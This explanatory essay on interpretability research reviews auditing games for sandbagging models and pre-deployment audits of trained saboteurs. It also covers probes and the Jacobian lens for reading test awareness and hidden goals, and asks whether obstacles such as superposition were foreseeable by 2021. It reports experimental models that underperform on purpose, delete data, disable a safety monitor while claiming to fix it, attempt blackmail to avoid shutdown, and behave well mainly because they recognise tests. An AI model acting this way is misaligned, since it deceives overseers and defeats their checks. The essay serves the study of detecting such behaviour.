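*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested probes under harder conditions, on models that conceal what they can do. Such concealment matters because developers decide on safeguards partly by testing whether a model has dangerous abilities. A red team trained five models. Two did worse on certain tests than they could have, unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless, but the red team gave some of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

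A "blue team" of three or four people had to identify the underperforming models. To win, it had to assign a probability of guilt of at least 90% to each guilty model and no more than 50% to each innocent one, and support its accusations with evidence that a referee could follow. Including innocent models made this a more realistic test than the earlier games, where every model had something to find.

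After 160 hours, the team had classified one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the two models with a hidden goal and wrongly flagged all three without one. Reading transcripts and trying different prompts caused most of the mistakes. The probes did better, indicating deception in one of the models with a hidden goal across many tasks, where other methods had been much less effective. But the odd habits also triggered the probes, and the team could not tell the true positive from the false ones. Nobody had an independent way to check the probes, or a set of similar enough cases known to have no hidden goal to calibrate them.

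In a second phase, the team could also train the models. Training on one correct worked example from a test was enough to restore the full ability of every guilty model. It sometimes improved the innocent models too, which made it better for removing the problem than for detecting it, and the team still classified only two of the five models correctly. Once the answers were known, the researchers tried sparse autoencoders and other probes, which showed some promise. They did not consider this strong evidence that the auditors could have won, because a signal is much easier to find when its expected location is known.

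Taylor and colleagues also declined to estimate how often such tools work, because they had only ten models, including five from an easier trial game, and a single team. Their underperforming models had learned this behavior directly, without reasoning about why. A model that decided on its own to underperform might be easier to detect, because its reasoning would leave traces, or harder, because it could adapt.

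### Audits before a release

Anthropic audits its models before releasing them and relies on the results to argue that they are unlikely to sabotage the company. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of this audit blind. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless versions.

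An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model. Sam Bowman, who plays a similar role in the real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, rated each saboteur more than 97% likely to be one, and wrote that he would "try hard to block broad deployment". The agent alone had caught only one saboteur, because its summary reports obscured the incriminating conversations among thousands of others. Bowman found them by reading the conversations with the worst scores.

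This is good evidence that the audit would catch a model that sabotages openly, and Treutlein and colleagues claimed only that. The saboteurs had not learned to hide from auditors or to notice that they were being tested. They were also exposed by their behaviour, such as disabling a safety monitor while claiming to have fixed it, and not by interpretability.

Interpretability has been more useful for investigating whether a model behaves well because it can tell that it is in a test, which its behaviour cannot show. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, published with the model in 2025 to describe its testing, included a long chapter on the model's internals. One part compared the model's internal representations at different stages of training. Olah's team at OpenAI had been working on this idea in 2019 under the name "model diffing", hoping it would let an overseer follow how a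 model changes. According to Transformer's news report *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, representations of ideas such as "fake or suspicious content" had grown stronger during training, and they became active on emails that researchers had written to tempt the model into blackmail.

When the researchers then suppressed these representations, the model mentioned much less often that it might be in a test, and in some cases it misbehaved more. Because they changed the internal state and observed the effect, this is evidence that recognising tests had contributed to the model's good behaviour, whereas a probe alone could only have shown that the recognition was there.

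In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. This is more informative than a record of the behaviour alone, because a model that makes a mistake needs different treatment from one that represents an action as forbidden and takes it anyway. Anthropic also found that Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use. It had seen only modest effects on behaviour but thought the trend deserved close attention.

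Outside readers have asked whether the cards' conclusions are too confident. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the card underestimates how often the model recognises tests, and that models of the same family, which may share blind spots, did much of the evaluation. Yudkowsky raised a stronger version of the second concern in 2021, when he asked how anyone could trust a powerful AI's explanations without some earlier reason to think it was aligned. The post does not claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

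### Words the model does not write

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, describes an ambitious attempt to read a model's unspoken reasoning. The researchers looked for internal representations that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does. Developers can also monitor the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but the model may leave things out.

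Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in a layer's activations would change the model's final layer, at the current token and at later ones. The researchers averaged this effect over a thousand varied texts to get one table of numbers, J, for each layer. Applying the lens to a list of activations h then takes one short calculation:

word scores = W · norm(J · h)

Here "norm" rescales the result, and W is the table the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for every next token. The highest-scoring words are the ones that these activations would tend, on average, to make the model say at some point. The researchers averaged over texts because they wanted to know what the model is disposed to say in general, and a single text would mix this up with what it is about to say in that text.

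They applied the lens to Sonnet 4.5 in a test where an AI assistant learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. The lens produced "leverage" and "scandal" as the model read the emails about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" when it read about the shutdown. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" also appeared before the model had written anything.

The researchers then removed the directions for about thirty such words, including "simulation" and "experiment", from the model's activations. The model stated that the situation was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs before the change and in 13 (about 7%) afterwards.

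After 180 clean runs, Hubinger's 2019 formula for clean trials would put the chance of blackmail in the next run at 1 in 182, or roughly 0.5%. Without recognition of the test, the observed rate was 7%, more than ten times that. This shows that the clean record depended partly on the model recognising the test, which the record itself could not reveal. The 7% is not an estimate of what the model would do in a real office, since removing these directions may have disturbed its reasoning in other ways. The researchers also pointed out that the model still refused in the great majority of runs, often on ethical grounds, so its good behaviour was not just a response to being tested.

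The researchers also returned to the model from the 2025 auditing game. On ordinary requests, including "What is 17 times 23?", the lens listed "reward" and "bias" among its top 25 words at the start of the answer. Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the hidden objective, and an older lens that skips the averaging step found neither word in the model that had it. The result is striking because nothing in such a question concerns rewards. But the researchers knew the objective and counted two words that matched it. An auditor who didn't know the objective would have had to pick those words out as important from a list dominated by "chat", "assistant" and "bot".

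Another model had learned to cheat on programming tasks and had become more broadly misaligned as a result. When it received a routine request to write a function that checks credit card numbers, the lens produced "fake", "secretly" and "fraud". The lens showed no sign of the problem on prompts unrelated to programming, so an auditor who used only those prompts would have missed it.

#### What the researchers would not claim

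The researchers expect the lens to be very useful for monitoring, but they are not comfortable claiming that it is enough, or that every sophisticated plan would show up in it. In their experiments, the representations that the lens reads accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations. When the researchers suppressed these representations, the model could still answer many multiple-choice questions and classify text, but it failed at reasoning that required several silent steps. Well-practised behaviour can therefore bypass the lens, and misbehaviour might too if training had reinforced it often enough.

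The lens can also show only concepts that fit in a single token. "Prompt injection", an attempt to take over a model's instructions through outside text, appears as two separate words, and a plan without a convenient name might not appear at all. A list of words does not show how they relate. "Threat" and "shutdown" could come from a plan to prevent a shutdown or from a correct reading of somebody else's email.

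The same paper introduced a training method that bears on a warning Olah gave in 2019. He had suggested using interpretability to give a model feedback on how it reaches its answers, but noted the danger that the model might learn only to look right. Anthropic's researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to state ethical principles whenever somebody interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Although they never trained it on the honesty tests, its dishonesty score on one of them fell from 0.25 to 0.07, and words such as "honest" and "ethical" became more common in the lens. When they removed the directions for these words, the score returned to 0.22, so the new representations had contributed to the improvement on that test. An auditor who later sees "honest" in the lens should still be cautious, since training put it there.

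### Complete understanding or useful tools

Since 2025, interpretability researchers have disagreed about what to aim for. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argued that year that interpretability was unlikely to become a reliable way to detect deception in very capable models, though he still considered it worthwhile as one safeguard among several. After disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, his team moved away from trying to reverse engineer whole networks. It now prefers problems where it can measure whether a method helps, and it tries the simplest method first.

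Other researchers still want the full explanation. OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers, for example, accepts weaker models in return for circuits that people can understand completely. The main argument for persisting is that a tool tested on planted goals has been shown to work only on goals like those. In the two-activation example, someone who understood how the model worked would know in advance that the probe would flag honest, convoluted answers, while someone who had only the probe's perfect score would not. A full explanation could also give an auditor a reason to say that a model has no hidden goal, which no number of successful detections can do.

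Nanda's side can point out that researchers have fallen far short of complete explanations even for models much weaker than today's, while partial tools have already changed how developers interpret their own tests. Linear probes beat sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful requests, and researchers needed only a rough lens to show that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended partly on recognising a test. If powerful models arrive before complete explanations do, developers will have only partial tools to inspect them.

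Much of the disagreement depends on whether different safeguards miss the same hidden goals. If an internal check and a behavioural test each miss half of all hidden goals, and their misses are unrelated, together they miss a quarter. A third such check would reduce this to an eighth, so several mediocre tools could be quite strong in combination. But a model that hides its goal well in conversation may also have internals that are especially hard to read, for instance because the goal operates through habits that need no deliberation. Adding more checks would then help much less. *AuditBench* offers some evidence of such overlap, since the models with the toughest secrecy training were harder to audit with almost every tool, whether or not the tool examined the model's internals.

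### The target for 2027

In April 2025, a month after Anthropic published its hidden-objective game, Dario Amodei set the company a goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. This was a target rather than a forecast, but it was more specific than almost anything the optimists had said between 2019 and 2021, because it named a date and required reliability. It covers more than hidden goals, though, and Anthropic could meet it while still missing the most important problems.

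As of October 2026, the target has between three and fifteen months left, depending on whether "by 2027" means the beginning or the end of the year. In *AuditBench*, the most successful configuration found 58% of planted behaviours, with ten guesses each, without looking inside the model. On models given the toughest training in concealing their planted behaviours, interpretability tools made a small AI investigator slightly less successful. The British auditors, who had probes and 240 hours across the two phases, classified two out of five models correctly.

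Anthropic's private tools may be better than these, and both studies used an open model from 2024 that differs from Claude in many ways. Anthropic's recent results on Claude are also more encouraging, particularly those in which changing an internal representation changed the model's behaviour. But none of that research measured how many hidden goals would be missed by an auditor who didn't already know what to look for.

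## Which obstacles could have been foreseen by 2021?

Interpretability tools can now find some hidden goals, but they explain only part of any large model. Most of the shortfall comes from the size of the models, superposition, explanations that look right but are wrong, and the limits of sparse dictionaries. The forecasts should be judged less harshly if people could not have foreseen these obstacles, because a forecaster can reason well from the evidence of the time and still be wrong.

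An obstacle can fairly be called foreseeable if a result or argument published by the end of 2021 pointed to it, and foreseen if one of the forecasters named it. An obstacle may meet just one of these conditions, since a forecaster can name a problem on a hunch or miss a warning published in a neighbouring field they don't read.

Anyone who knows what went wrong can search the old literature for a warning that fits. Many warnings from those years were mistaken, such as the early doubts that anyone could really understand an image network, so counting only the ones that came true would make the pessimists look wiser than they were. Whether an obstacle was foreseeable therefore depends on how strong the warning looked at the time and what evidence there was against it.

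### Size

The forecasters foresaw that interpretability might not scale to larger models. Hubinger devoted a section of *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* to the possibility that it would break down as AI became more powerful. He wrote that Olah's hopes depended heavily on how much harder interpretability would get as models got stronger. Filan and Olah also raised this concern, and by 2021 it was Olah's main worry.

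However, forecasters mostly treated the size of networks as a labour problem. Olah proposed looking for recurring patterns, which would save labour, or recruiting a thousand auditors, which would supply it. Both proposals assume that each piece of a network makes sense once somebody studies it. Lieberum and colleagues found the important pieces of Chinchilla fairly easily but could not cleanly describe what those pieces computed, a difficulty no forecaster had clearly predicted.

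Redundancy, a related obstacle, was foreseeable from work on making networks smaller. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) surveyed more than 300 works on the insides of neural networks, including earlier findings that deleting most of a network's weights often causes little or no loss of performance. It warned that the contribution of an unimportant or redundant neuron may be hard to detect by disabling it. Researchers met a similar problem in GPT-2, where backup attention heads took over when the name mover heads were disabled.

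In 2021, Pope had mentioned a likely cause of this redundancy, the random noise that developers often add during training. He saw this as a reason for optimism, because a redundant network should be easier to steer. But redundancy also makes it harder to be sure that disabling a mechanism has removed the behaviour.

### Superposition

Researchers on language had studied a form of superposition before any of the forecasts. Their subject was word vectors, lists of numbers that a program assigns to words so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. Each word gets only one list, however many meanings it has. "Tie", for example, can mean a piece of clothing, a drawn match or a physical act. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, argued that its vector is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors its separate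 meanings would have had:

v(tie) ≈ α₁v(tie₁) + α₂v(tie₂) + α₃v(tie₃) + …

In their mathematical model of how text is generated, each weight is the share of the word's uses that have that meaning. If 90% of uses refer to clothing and 10% to drawn matches, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1.

To test this, they merged pairs of unrelated words into single invented words and compared the vectors of the invented words with the predicted sums. For one standard kind of word vector, the average cosine similarity was 0.91 with ten merged pairs and 0.77 with 30,000. (A value of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction.)

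The equation alone cannot recover the meanings, because there are infinitely many ways to write one vector as a sum of others. Arora and his co-authors therefore looked for about 2,000 shared directions, which they called "discourse atoms", such that each word's vector is close to a sum of only a few. Researchers later used the same idea to build dictionaries for language models. *Extending and Improving Wordnet via Unsupervised Word Embeddings* (2017) reports that the recovered meanings were about as accurate as a competent non-native speaker's knowledge of English. *xSense* (2018) applied a type of sparse autoencoder to word vectors and linked its dictionary to the discourse atoms.

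In March 2021, *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues) extended dictionary learning to transformers, building one dictionary for the activations of all twelve layers of Google's language model BERT. One entry responded to "left" as a verb, as in "he left his family". It did not separate this use from the others in the model's input, but it did so almost completely by the fourth layer. Another entry responded to converted measurements such as "56 inches (140 cm)", a pattern the researchers had not expected. They preferred dictionaries to probes because a probe can only confirm structure that somebody already suspects. Defenders of sparse autoencoders gave critics the same argument in 2025.

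The Circuits team could have drawn on these ideas. One of Yun's co-authors was the neuroscientist Bruno Olshausen. Arora and colleagues cite his 1997 work with David Field as an early use of the mathematical technique of sparse coding. Olah and colleagues thanked Olshausen in 2020 for his comments and support.

Evidence from image networks also suggested that single neurons might be the wrong unit of analysis. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) collected the images that most excited a single neuron and those that most excited a random mixture of neurons in the same layer. Both sets seemed equally coherent in a digit classifier and in AlexNet, and they concluded that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) reports hidden neurons that respond to unrelated things. An image synthesized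 to excite one of them combined a yellow dog with a bathtub.

The evidence on neurons was mixed, though. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites a finding that single neurons match human concepts more closely than random directions do. This was a good reason to keep studying neurons, but it also fits with superposition, since a neuron can match a concept better than a random direction does and still carry several features. Szegedy's comparison relied on the researchers' impressions of which images belonged together, so it may partly show how easily people find a common theme.

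Superposition was therefore foreseeable, and Olah and colleagues named it and suggested remedies in 2020. The 2019 forecasts gave it less attention, although Szegedy's result was already six years old. Shah imagined finding a single neuron that detects deception, and Hubinger described Olah's route to full understanding as inspecting every neuron.

Even in 2021 it was hard to know how severe the problem would be in language models. Yun and colleagues wrote that the individual numbers in a transformer's activations "are not semantically meaningful", but they were referring to the activations passed between layers. It was still reasonable to hope that the neurons inside each layer would be easier to interpret.

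### Explanations that look right

The clearest early warning about false explanations concerned saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues compared maps of normally trained networks with maps of networks whose parameters they had reset or that had been trained on shuffled labels. Several popular methods gave nearly identical maps in both cases. The maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all.

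*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) used saliency maps as a case study of how researchers can mislead themselves. People notice edges, so a map that traces the edges of a cat looks like a sensible explanation of why a network classified the image as a cat. The paper also described experiments in which saliency maps gave people little or no help predicting what a network would do. Meanwhile, researchers had applied such maps to medical images.

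Leavitt and Morcos thought that work on single neurons had similar weaknesses. They pointed out that a picture of a neuron's ideal input can be unlike anything the neuron normally responds to. Suppose a neuron detects random noise in images of 28 by 28 pixels, where each pixel varies independently around mid-grey with a standard deviation of 1. The most probable single image is uniform grey, so a search for the ideal input may return a blank grey square. But a typical noise image is about √784 = 28 units away from uniform grey, and nearly all noise images lie within two or three units of that distance.

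Critics listed the 2020 Circuits article among works whose claims, they said, rested only on visualisation or other qualitative evidence. That was unfair to the claims about curve detectors, which Olah's team had tested in several other ways, but more accurate for those about most other neurons.

Olah and colleagues had themselves asked, seven months earlier, for claims that could be proved wrong, and Filan's review questioned what can be learned from the images that most strongly activate a neuron. Researchers had therefore foreseen the general danger.

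In April 2021, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues extended the warning to language models in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They examined the sentences that most strongly activated a chosen neuron in BERT's final layer and found that a seemingly consistent pattern could be illusory. One cause was that any collection of text covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences. For example, a neuron that responds to both questions and song titles will look like a question detector in a collection without song titles. They advised researchers to repeat their experiments on several collections.

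Researchers have learned from these warnings, but the problem remains. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained a dictionary on a transformer with shuffled weights, which was much the same control that Adebayo had used. Newer methods involve changing a model's activations and observing the effect, which should be more reliable than looking at examples. But Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that some of these methods can also create illusions. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues answered that Makelov's definition of an illusion would reject even intuitive and desirable explanations, and that the illusions his group found in practice came from how it had trained and evaluated the methods. They agreed that the group's examples had advanced the field.

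*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) judges that causal and mechanistic work comes closer to Leavitt and Morcos's standard than older work does, but still has structural limitations. A claim precise enough to guide repairs needs a stable unit to intervene on, predictable effects, and clear criteria for failure. Sparse dictionaries have trouble providing a stable unit, since two training runs on the same activations can produce largely different entries.

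### What the literature did not show

The early work on dictionaries gave little hint of how much they would leave unexplained. Yun and colleagues wrote each list of activations as

x = Φα + ε

where Φ is the dictionary, α says how active each entry is, and ε is whatever remains. They assumed that ε was random noise, small compared with x. Arora's equations contain a similar error term. In Claude 3 Sonnet the remainder was far from small, and the dictionary lacked concepts that the model plainly knew. The symbol was in the equations, but no published result had suggested that it might hide something important.

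Arora's model contained one indirect clue that rare concepts would be hard to find. Under the model, a meaning that accounts for 1% of a word's uses has a weight of only 0.01 in the word's vector, which the error could easily swamp. This reasoning does not carry over exactly to a transformer, whose activations change with context, so a rare feature may be strongly active when it appears. But leaving out a rare feature still adds little to the average error that training reduces, so a dictionary of limited size is likely to leave it out. A careful reader might have worked this out in 2021, but it took more than one step, and the success of 2,000 atoms made the task look small.

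The evidence on simple baselines was misleading. Yun and colleagues gave the activity of their "left" dictionary entry to a simple classifier that predicted whether the word was a verb. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 96.5%. A version of BERT trained to label parts of speech scored 96.3%, and an older program scored 94.1%. A reader could reasonably have taken this as a sign that dictionaries would compete with supervised methods.

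But the test covered only one word, and the two tools used for comparison were general ones that label every word. The comparison lacked a linear probe trained on the same activations for the same task. A baseline of this kind outperformed sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful requests in 2025. Leavitt and Morcos had already complained that many studies of saliency maps lacked a proper baseline. Räuker's survey also cites a 2020 experiment by Judy Borowski and colleagues, in which ordinary photographs helped people predict a neuron's responses better than feature visualisation did. By 2021 there was good reason to test any elaborate tool against a simple one, though no evidence that this particular tool would fail.

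It was clear enough that AI would advance faster than interpretability, but nobody put a useful number on the difference. Räuker and colleagues note that the computing power used to train machine learning systems grew by ten orders of magnitude between 2010 and 2022, or doubled about every four months. Much of that growth had already happened when Olah gave his interview. He measured the scale gap against the largest models of 2021 but did not estimate how fast models were growing, and Yudkowsky, who worried most about speed, left his number of years blank.

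Olah came close to foreseeing this in 2019, when he found it reassuring that designs based on understanding had trouble beating trial and error. The same difficulty implied that companies could keep building stronger models without understanding them, which is roughly what happened.

### Was the early work unproductive?

Räuker and colleagues criticised the field as a whole. They called the state of interpretability research in 2022 "largely unproductive" because it had produced few tools that engineers used on real systems. Researchers often tested their methods on small networks and simple tasks, and presented only their best results, which makes methods look better than they are and favours those suited to simple computations. Researchers also too often treated a plausible hypothesis about a neuron as a conclusion. The survey cites the work on curve detectors as an example of how explaining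 even a very simple function could take experts many hours.

Räuker and colleagues wanted researchers to explain neurons and tasks chosen at random, or chosen by an opponent to be difficult. They also wanted benchmarks, such as tests of whether a tool helps people find flaws planted in a network.

Olah and colleagues had answered part of this criticism in advance. In 2020 they wrote that the interpretability community was anxious about seeming too qualitative to be scientific. They argued that the discovery of cells was also a qualitative result, and that microscopes had languished for about fifty years before Robert Hooke's *Micrographia*, with its drawings of cells, showed what they were for. They saw interpretability as a natural science without agreed methods or standards. On this view, researchers should first ask whether a statement about a network is true, and usefulness may come later.

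The comparison is a reasonable defence of exploration but a weak forecast. It starts from an instrument that succeeded, and many neglected instruments probably deserved their neglect. Fifty years is also much longer than most people in this dispute expected to have.

The two sides disagreed less than the word "unproductive" suggests. Räuker et al. agreed that exploratory work was valuable and should continue, that several techniques had proven useful, and that reverse engineering networks was a very valuable, if ambitious, goal. They differed with Olah largely over how much emphasis such work should get.

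Later work has supported their demand for harder tests. Zimmermann and colleagues found that people understood randomly chosen neurons less well than the published examples implied. In *AuditBench*, interpretability tools often added little. But the exploratory tradition led to the experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which researchers suppressed representations of being tested and saw the model's behaviour change. Those experiments might not have happened if the field had worked only on tools that engineers could use in 2022.

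### Naming a problem and measuring it

Forecasters can identify an obstacle without knowing how hard it will be to overcome. Olah named size and superposition, but he also gave reasons to think they might be manageable. Circuits contained recurring patterns, larger models might have clearer features, and researchers might be able to unfold polysemantic neurons into pure ones. Each of these ideas had some evidence behind it, and each has partly worked. He was wrong mainly about how much they would help, which he could not have learned from the literature of the time.

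Some researchers judged the difficulty of interpretability largely from their own experience. In the comments on *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Ben Pace contrasted Olah, who kept making progress and saw no reason it should stop, with Jessica Taylor, a researcher who had made little progress on understanding machine learning systems and saw no reason to expect full understanding. Pace also quoted Paul Christiano, who thought that a few failed attempts are little evidence of how hard a problem is, since researchers sometimes solve such problems after ten years of effort. Christiano's point weakens Taylor's case for pessimism, but a few early successes on image models are equally weak evidence for optimism.

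A direct measurement might have been possible. Wei Dai suggested in the same discussion that someone try to translate an entire toy network of about 100 neurons into readable code and see whether this worked. If not, he asked what the earliest meaningful test would be. Goh pointed instead to the team's work on a vision model.

Even in the tiny transformer that Bricken and colleagues studied in 2023, the dictionaries of features left part of the computation unexplained. The same experiment in 2020 would probably have revealed both superposition and this gap, in a model too small for its size to be the explanation. Olah had reasons to study larger models instead, since he regarded his own early work on very small networks as a dead end and believed that larger models were easier to understand.
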